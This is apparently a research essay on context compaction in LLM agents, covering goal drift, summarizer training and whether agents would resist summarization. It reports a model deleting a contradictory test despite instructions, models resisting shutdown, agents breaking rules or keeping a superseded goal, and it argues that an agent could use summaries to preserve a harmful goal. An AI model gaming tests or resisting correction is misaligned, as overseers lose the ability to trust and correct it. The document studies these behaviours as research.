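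There is less evidence about agents repeating attempts that have already failed. In *CompAct-Bench*, agents reopened a settled question in 30% of the failed runs where this could be judged, but fewer than 4% of failed runs had a summary that lost or reopened such a question. Summaries therefore probably weren't the main cause. The benchmark has no comparison group that kept the full history, so it doesn't measure how often agents would have reopened settled questions without compaction.

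A summary can even help a stuck agent finish its task. In one case, an agent had gone through about fifty candidates in 145 rounds without identifying the literary critic it was looking for. Eleven of the twelve summaries led mostly to correct answers, and successful runs took a median of 14 further actions, compared with 49 for the agent that kept its full history. Most of the summaries only listed what the agent had searched for and which clues remained open. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary also pointed out two promising search results that the agent had overlooked, and labelled the connection between them unconfirmed.

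### When a general description is enough

Suppose a coding agent has fixed five bugs in its own work, all involving unusual inputs such as an empty list. Its summary could replace all five with "I tend to miss edge cases." That would help the agent with new code, because it would know to test an empty list there too. If the description were wrong, the agent would waste a few minutes on unnecessary tests. A flattering description, such as "I handle edge cases well", would be riskier because the agent might skip tests it needed.

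Suppose the agent has written a test for a payment function but never run it. The agent can't learn this from a description of its habits, and even an accurate description could mislead it. If it usually runs its tests, and a summary mentions this one without giving a result, the agent could easily assume that the test passed. D.B. shows how someone can fill such a gap with older memories. He knew what he was like, but his family said the few memories he offered in response to cue words were mixtures of fragments from his distant past.

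The agent's files wouldn't settle the matter, since the test looks the same whether or not anyone has run it. Some checks on the summary wouldn't settle it either. Chen and colleagues let an agent continue with its full history while the summary was being prepared, then compared the summary with what the agent did next. This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. But the comparison covers only the next few steps, and an agent might not rely on the test result until its final report.

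Running the test again would solve the problem, and that is easy for many coding tasks. In *CompAct-Bench*, agents that had already edited the code succeeded about 87% of the time whether or not they had run tests before compaction. But the agent has to know there is something to check, and writing "not run" beside the test's name in the summary is enough for that.

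## Whether a goal-directed agent would resist summarizing itself

Compaction can also change what an agent is trying to achieve. According to older literature on advanced AI, a goal-directed agent would try to prevent such changes. This suggests that it might resist compaction.

### Goal-content integrity

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the previous year, that AI systems will want to preserve their utility functions, the rules that assign a value to each possible outcome. If a system changes its own goals even slightly, it may act badly from then on by its current standards. For example, an agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them, and would then work against its original goal.

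*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns more.

Both allow for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others can trust its promises or believe its threats. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes too many resources for how rarely it matters. Omohundro thought this second case unlikely, but it is close to what happens in compaction, where space is limited.

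Bostrom adds that software agents may be able to swap memories and copy themselves, so keeping the same goals could matter more to their survival than keeping the same body or memories. Such an agent might not resist losing its history if it kept its goals.

The argument that an agent would resist compaction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. After compaction, the agent's actions depend on its goals as the summary describes them.
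2. A summary that loses information may change those goals.
3. The agent can foresee this.
4. The agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them.
5. So it has a reason to prevent compaction.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the view behind premise 4. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to pursue any goal it has, because the old goal is no longer its own. Keeping a goal can therefore be sensible, but instrumental rationality doesn't require it. However, an agent would have to decide about compaction while it still had the old goal. If it chose whatever best served its present goals, it would count a likely change in those goals as a reason against compaction. That is enough for premise 4, which claims only that the agent has such a reason.

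### Where the goal is

Premise 1 is true of some goals but not others:

| Where the goal is | Example | What compaction can do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A trained tendency to protect private data | Nothing to the tendency itself |
| A fixed system prompt | "Maximize the fund's profits" | Nothing to the wording, though the summary may affect how the agent applies it |
| The history only | An aim the user mentioned in conversation | Drop it or change it |

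Many agents have their main task in the second place. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Codex restores its initial context after compaction.

Aims that are only in the history can be lost in compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* scattered 20 project requirements, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3, through a conversation of 88 turns. After three rounds of compaction, 46% were still correct and 53% were gone. The model tended to replace them with ordinary defaults, much as Bartlett's participants turned canoes into boats. These requirements were about how to do the project, though, and a summary is more likely to keep the project's main purpose.

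Keeping the exact wording doesn't always protect a goal either. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to write code that would pass a set of tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An instruction not to change the tests stayed in context throughout. The model obeyed it in all six runs without memory, but cheated in all six when given a note from earlier tasks. In the run shown, it cited the note, dismissed the instruction as boilerplate and deleted the contradictory check.

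### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested it with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without telling it to switch. The drift score measures how far this pressure reduced the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2.

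When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions, and then switch back. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy them.

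To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long, meaningless message of the same length, and most drift scores fell substantially. When they replaced the agent's own responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that agents drift mainly because they imitate what they have been doing, not because the goal is far back in the context. However, most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

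If that is right, compaction could sometimes protect a goal by removing dozens of examples of profit-seeking that the agent might otherwise imitate, while leaving the system prompt in place. An agent that wanted to keep its goal would then have a reason to welcome compaction. None of these experiments included compaction, so nobody knows whether a summary would stop the pattern or preserve it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, although the system prompt still stated the right goal. Across all the tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. A summary that describes a mistaken course of action might have the same effect on the agent that continues from it.

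An agent's trained values also influence which way it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 requests in a row, with a standing rule that favored one value over another. In one case, the rule favored speed over an extra security check, and comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth request. It drifted far less when the rule favored security and the comments argued for speed. The other two models mostly kept to the rule in both cases. If compaction lost a rule that conflicted with an agent's trained values, the agent would be unlikely to keep following it.

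### What an agent can foresee

Premise 3 is true only if the agent knows that compaction is coming and that the summary might change its goal. Most software compacts without consulting the agent, though some, such as UK AISI's, can warn it first.

Some models seem to detect when they are running out of context space. Fortune (2025) reported on what the AI company Cognition calls "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached its limit, it began summarizing its work unprompted, made quicker decisions and sometimes left tasks unfinished. Summarizing unprompted is nearly the opposite of resisting a summary, and it doesn't show that the model expected its goals to change.

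### The cost of stopping

Even if all four premises are true, an agent's reason to prevent compaction may be too weak to act on. An agent with a full context can't continue without removing something, so refusing every form of compaction usually means stopping.

Suppose an agent is gradually moving a fund out of high-emission companies. By its own standards, finishing is worth 100 and stopping now is worth 30. Each compaction has a probability *p* of changing its goal, and later summaries never restore the original. If the agent needs *n* more compactions and a changed goal leads to an outcome worth *A*, continuing is better when

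(1 − *p*)ⁿ × 100 + [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × *A* > 30

If each compaction has a 2% risk of changing the goal, the goal has an 82% chance of surviving ten compactions. If an agent with a changed goal would achieve nothing (*A* = 0), continuing is worth 82. If it would do damage (*A* = −500), continuing is worth about −10, and the agent should stop.

The table shows the largest number of compactions for which continuing is still better than stopping:

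| Risk per compaction | Changed goal worth 0 | Changed goal worth −100 | Changed goal worth −500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59 | 21 | 6 |
| 5% | 23 | 8 | 2 |
| 23% | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The 23% risk is an estimate from the experiment with 20 project requirements, assuming each round was equally risky. It is probably much too high for an agent's main goal. Stopping would therefore make sense only if the agent expected a very careless summary or a very harmful successor.

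An agent that writes its own summary also has the easier option of copying its goal into the summary word for word. If this reduced the risk of the goal changing to 0.1% per compaction, the goal would have a 99% chance of surviving ten compactions. Continuing would then be worth about 94, even if a changed goal is worth −500.

Bostrom's exception for the storage a goal takes up hardly applies here, because a thousand-word summary may need only one sentence to state the goal. A goal-directed agent should therefore try to control what the summary includes, and should object mainly when something else writes it badly. An agent with a harmful goal could likewise use its summaries to preserve that goal.

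### Agents that choose when to compact

Some systems let the agent decide when to compact, which gives it a chance to refuse. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models a summarizing tool. At intervals, the software prompted the model to check a short list of conditions. The model was supposed to compact after finishing a subtask, but not in the middle of a derivation or when stuck. The original question always stayed in the context word for word.

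With GLM-4.7-Flash, average accuracy on three web-research tests was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% |
| Compaction at a fixed threshold | 41.5% |
| The model decides, without the list | 41.0% |
| The model decides, with the list | 46.4% |

The models usually chose to compact before they reached the fixed threshold. Without the list, some used the tool at bad moments and others hardly used it.

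An agent can have good reasons to postpone compaction that are unrelated to its goals. In a mathematics test of a small model with regular summaries, 40% of the changes in the model's answers were from right to wrong. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%, although a real agent wouldn't know when its answer was correct.

In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tried this with seven newer models, using no regular checks and one paragraph of guidance, which said that the user's facts and standing instructions must survive. In sessions of just over 100 turns, Claude Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times, always between tasks, and never let its context exceed 80,000 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol compacted about eight times. Both models cut costs with little loss of accuracy and followed the standing instructions in more than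 99% of replies.

Two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder, never used the main compaction tool. This is only weak evidence of resistance, because both used a second tool to replace some old results with short notes. They also had room for a million tokens, so they could finish without compacting.

Developers have also begun to train agents to compact. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to compact, what to keep and how to continue. Salle and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, includes summarizing in its model's reinforcement learning. Agents trained this way have learned to compact because it helps them finish tasks, so they are less likely to resist it in general.

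### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent will resist compaction to protect its goals. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of resistance. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an environment in which models had resisted shutdown, and found that they complied once the instructions were clear. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents would break rules when doing so was useful. They rarely did, but they did so more often when the task was hard or impossible to complete otherwise, while raising the stakes had less effect.

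Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a tool for declining compaction. They would vary whether the agent's goal was only in the history or also in a fixed system prompt, and whether the summarizer was known to drop goals. An agent protecting its goal should decline most often when the goal was only in the history and the summarizer was known to drop goals. If it declined equally often in every condition, it might just be avoiding an interruption. The instructions would have to state that declining was allowed, to avoid the ambiguity that affected the shutdown experiments.

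### The user's instructions and the agent's goals

Goal-content integrity would not necessarily protect a user's instructions. If the museum agent's only final goal is to finish the merge, it loses nothing by its own standards when the summary leaves out the curator's instruction to ask before deleting, because asking slows it down. If its final goal is to do what the curator wants, it has a good reason to keep the instruction. But agents' summaries lose many such instructions, so users can't assume the agent will preserve them.

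An agent that firmly protected its goals would cause a different problem when the user wanted to change them. In another test by Menon and colleagues, agents pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have failed to notice the change or been imitating their earlier actions, rather than defending a goal.

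Compaction might make such changes even harder. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that summaries weaken the effect of recent updates on an agent's next action, and lists goal revisions among the updates that matter most. If the curator decided halfway through to have two databases instead of one, an agent working from a summary might keep building one, even if it wasn't trying to preserve its old goal.

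## Whether the case for human memory carries over to engineered summarizers

What a summarizer is for determines whether it has malfunctioned when it loses a goal or an instruction. Schacter's defence of memory also depends on function, since calling an error a by-product assumes that the process behind it has some other function. Philosophers have two main accounts of what gives a thing its function.

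### Two accounts of function

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains this difference through the heart's evolutionary history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. The sound played no part in this. Philosophers call this a selected-effects account, and Millikan calls the function it identifies a proper function. On this account, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why it counts as malfunctioning.

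Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines function without reference to history. On his causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system, and the analyst chooses the ability. The heart's function in circulation is to pump blood, but its sound could have a function in medical diagnosis. The account has more trouble with malfunction, because a part that contributes nothing to an ability has no function relative to that ability.

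Schacter made no claim about evolutionary origins in 2012, so his argument mostly requires only that constructive memory play a causal role. If recombining pieces of old events helps people plan, it has that role regardless of its evolutionary history.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979) against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. They objected that biologists divided an organism into traits and invented a purpose for each. If one story failed, biologists tried another, and if a trait worked badly, they called it a trade-off that benefited the whole organism. Trade-offs exist, but someone who reasons this way will never find evidence against their view. Someone defending compaction could likewise claim a benefit for every detail a summary loses.

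### When selection could favor a false belief

McKay and Dennett make an evolutionary version of the useful-error claim in *The Evolution of Misbelief*. They distinguish false beliefs caused by a breakdown in a person's belief system from those that arise when it is working normally. They argue that natural selection has directly favored some "misbeliefs themselves, not just the systems that produce them".

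An error is adaptive only if being wrong itself helps, as an unrealistically hopeful view of an illness might by helping the patient recover. A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast would not meet this standard, because the detector's sensitivity is useful but the false alarm isn't.

*Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) reports that some commentators saw no convincing evidence for evolved misbeliefs, while others thought the evidence was obvious. Millikan doubted that even overly positive views of oneself qualified. Boyer extended the idea to memory, arguing that many supposed distortions suggest a system that balances the effort of acquiring information against the benefit of making relevant decisions. His argument is closer to the budget claim, because it describes an efficient system without showing that the errors themselves are helpful.

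### Summarizers with hand-written prompts

Millikan's account also covers artifacts, which can get their functions from their makers' intentions. OpenClaw's makers prompt its summarizer to include the user's constraints, so it malfunctioned whenever it lost the user's instruction in the inbox experiment, even if the loss was a by-product.

Prompts can also acquire functions through copying. Min and Chen quote a line from the Codex prompt, "What remains to be done (clear next steps)", and the prompt Jiang and colleagues used in their experiments contains the same words. If developers keep copying a line because it helps agents finish tasks, helping them finish becomes the line's proper function. There is no sign that anyone has copied a prompt because it loses instructions.

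On Cummins's account, the answer depends on whether we choose to explain the ability to finish the merge or the ability to finish it as the curator wanted, and the account gives no basis for choosing between them.

### How training on outcomes works

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection. A typical version works like this:

1. An agent attempts the same task several times, compacting its history whenever the context fills up.
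2. A program or another model checks each result and assigns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

In a common method called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

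If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. When the software also applies each attempt's advantage to the words of its summaries, the model can learn to write useful summaries without anyone specifying what they should contain. But a poor summary in an attempt that succeeds by luck receives the same credit as a good one.

Some systems use rewards to train only the agent that reads the summaries. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with web-research agents in *ReSum*. Their summarizer learned separately by imitating more than 9,000 summaries from a larger model, so the reward did not affect how it wrote summaries.

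Adding summaries raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across three agents and three benchmarks. Training the agents added another 4.4 points according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives 8.2. Much of the benefit probably came from letting agents continue working, because those without summaries had to stop when their context was full. In a test with a different agent, the advantage on one benchmark fell from 6.8 points with a 32,000-token window to 2.3 with a 128,000-token window.

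Cursor also rewards the summaries that its coding model, Composer, writes. According to Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons*, the final reward applies to everything the model writes during an attempt. They compared Composer's summaries with those from a highly tuned prompt, which was thousands of tokens long and produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's own prompt was little more than a request to summarize the conversation. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens and halved the "error from compaction", presumably the resulting drop in benchmark scores.

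To isolate the effect of training the summaries, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, trained two versions of an agent with compaction but included the summaries' words in the training of only one. With the model GLM-4.5-Air, including them raised the success rate from 64.5% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.7% to 26.2% on a test of command-line tasks. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, so rewarding success doesn't always make summaries shorter.

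An example from *AutoCompact* suggests that adding rewards to imitation training can improve a summarizer's recommendations. A summarizer trained by imitation recorded an unresolved syntax error but recommended finishing anyway, and the run failed. On the same task, a version trained with rewards recommended checking the work first, and that run succeeded.

### Rewarding the same behavior

Final success is a noisy measure of any one summary, because much else happens in a long run. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the agent behaves differently after compaction than it would have with its full history. Training maximizes

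task reward − *λ* × difference in behavior

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The difference is the average of

ln [*p*(action given the summary) / *p*(action given the full history)]

over the actions the agent takes after compaction. The real system calculates this for each token.

Suppose the museum agent would ask the curator before deleting 95% of the time with its full history, but only 5% of the time after a summary that dropped her instruction. The difference is

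0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65

A summary that left the agent just as likely to ask would score zero.

The researchers tested this method, RECAP, with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. These are the shares of tasks it completed:

| Training | Context | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| None | 32,000 tokens, compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
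| Task reward | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Task reward | 32,000 tokens, compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Task reward and behavior penalty | 32,000 tokens, compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Before training, the compacted agent was 8.5 points behind on web research. With RECAP, it was one point behind an agent trained without compaction, which is well within the variation between runs. The gap on coding barely changed, going from 4.0 to 4.4 points.

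Better summaries were only part of the improvement. The penalty also trains the agent's actions after compaction. It raised web-research accuracy from 58.2% to 60.3% when applied only to those actions, but lowered accuracy to 56.7% when applied only to the summaries.

### What a reward selects

On Millikan's account, a trained summarizer's habits can have proper functions that nobody intended, if the habits became common because they led to success. But training can also spread habits that didn't contribute to the reward. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by size. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects for size, not color. Similarly, training may select for finishing tasks and also spread a habit of dropping rules that the reward doesn't depend on.

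Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue, and that the agent needs its rules only to continue correctly. RECAP's penalty might protect some rules, but it covers only the actions before the next compaction. If the museum agent won't consider deleting anything until after that, dropping the curator's instruction doesn't increase the penalty. The penalty also preserves any mistakes the agent would have made with its full history.

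Training with rewards can lead an agent to keep requirements that affect success in its summaries. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 score summaries from 0 to 5 on how well they preserved the task's requirements. The average was 3.67 for an agent trained without compaction and 4.00 for one trained with it, the largest improvement on any of five measures. These were coding tasks, where missing a requirement often makes a test fail.

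A badly chosen reward can even add errors that summarizing itself would not cause. *MaxIM* (2026) found that rewarding summaries only for containing enough information encouraged speculative claims. On chat conversations, this reward led to a contradiction rate of 6.48%, compared with 4.27% for the full method, which also rewarded consistency and success at the task.

### Where people and agents differ

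An agent's whole history can fit on disk but not in its context. Human memory is somewhat similar, since people store more detail than they can easily retrieve. But software can load any saved line into the context at any moment, whereas people need an outside aid, such as a written note, to retrieve any detail on demand.

An agent's log can also survive compaction. Saving it to disk didn't raise scores in the tests by Salle and colleagues, but a person or program could still use the log to correct a summary.

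The comparison is weaker still for planning. Schacter's argument depends on the idea that the process people use to imagine the future also causes some memory errors. A language model's ability to plan depends largely on its weights, which compaction doesn't change. Summarizers do draw inferences and propose next steps, and these can be wrong. But the comparison would hold only if making a summarizer more accurate made an agent worse at planning, and nobody has shown that it does.

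The benefits and harms of compaction can also fall on different people, as when a curator has to repair the damage from a prompt she didn't write. Someone who misremembers an event usually also benefits from a flexible memory, and natural selection acts on the combined effect of those harms and benefits on that person's reproduction. Training a summarizer won't reduce a user's losses unless those losses affect the reward.

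### Removing the error and keeping the benefit

If we can remove an error without losing the benefit, the error isn't a necessary by-product. The same error may be unavoidable in a brain, which nobody can redesign, but easy to prevent in a program. The fix also has to use few enough resources to leave the benefit intact.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, provide the most direct test. They trained summarizers to compress a model's reasoning about mathematics problems and logic puzzles. The reward was higher when the model, given only the summary, predicted much the same next steps as it had with the full text. Training used no correct answers. Programs then checked what share of the items in the reasoning the summaries kept, and what share of the items in the summaries were absent from the reasoning or inconsistent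 with it:

| Task | Items kept, before and after training | Unsupported items, before and after | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B model | 22%, 27% | 29.5%, 6.8% | 1.5 points |
| Mathematics, 1.5B model | 23%, 24% | 31.6%, 15.5% | 1.3 points |
| Zebra puzzles | 23%, 38% | 20.7%, 6.7% | 3.2 points |
| Sokoban puzzles | 53%, 59% | 3.3%, 0.9% | 7.6 points |
| Futoshiki puzzles | 33%, 57% | 12.3%, 2.4% | 12.0 points |

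The share of unsupported items fell by at least half in every case while accuracy rose, so most of these errors were not needed for the benefit. Omissions were harder to avoid, since the trained summaries still left out 41% to 76% of the items.

The untrained summaries often ran into the length limit, and the reward included a penalty for this. But learning to be brief doesn't explain the gains. In a separate test, training with only the length penalty lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 48.1%, while training with the full reward raised it to 59.3%.

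In another experiment, Cao and Xie gave a small model 64 unrelated multiplication problems in one prompt. It answered 46.9% correctly when it kept all its earlier work in context, and 74.0% when the software regularly cut the context to the question and the last 256 tokens of work. Trained summaries raised this to 82.2%, and an accurate rule-generated record of which problems were done raised it to 87.5%. Much of the benefit came from removing old text, and the most accurate record worked best.

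Other errors pass the test too. Min and Chen's filter can only delete entries from a summary, yet it made agents more reliable without increasing their token use. A separate extractor preserved more than 90% of users' instructions, and *Governance Decay* (2026) found that pinning an organization's rules outside the summary reduced violations to zero.

### How the three claims fare

The budget claim transfers best, because any limited memory has to discard something. Colaco and Lahjouji derive a minimum error rate that applies to every kind of compressed memory:

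*P*(error) ≥ (*H* − *B* − 1) / log₂ *N*

Here *H* is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, *B* is the memory's capacity, both in bits, and *N* is the number of possible answers. Suppose an agent must report 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts but can store only 10 bits. Then *H* and log₂ *N* are both 20, so the chance of at least one mistake in the report is at least 45%. The true minimum is higher, but this bound is enough to show that training can't eliminate the risk. Training on outcomes can still help a summarizer use its space well, as Composer's short summaries suggest. The claim doesn't justify losing a ten-word instruction from a summary with room for a thousand words.

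The claim that memory errors are by-products of a useful process applies only partly to engineered summarizers. Compaction is often useful, and it also produces errors. But developers can prevent many of the invented details and lost instructions while keeping the benefit, so those errors are defects in particular summarizers. The claim is more convincing for wrong guesses about which details will matter, because a summarizer has to make those guesses in advance.

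There is no good evidence for the useful-error claim, and in experiments by Cao and Xie, agents did better as their summaries became more accurate. Training could still produce a useful error in principle. If a summarizer falsely wrote that the curator had demanded a final check, and agents that read this did better work, training would reinforce the false statement, which would then have a proper function on Millikan's account. But a summary that recommended a final check would probably work just as well.
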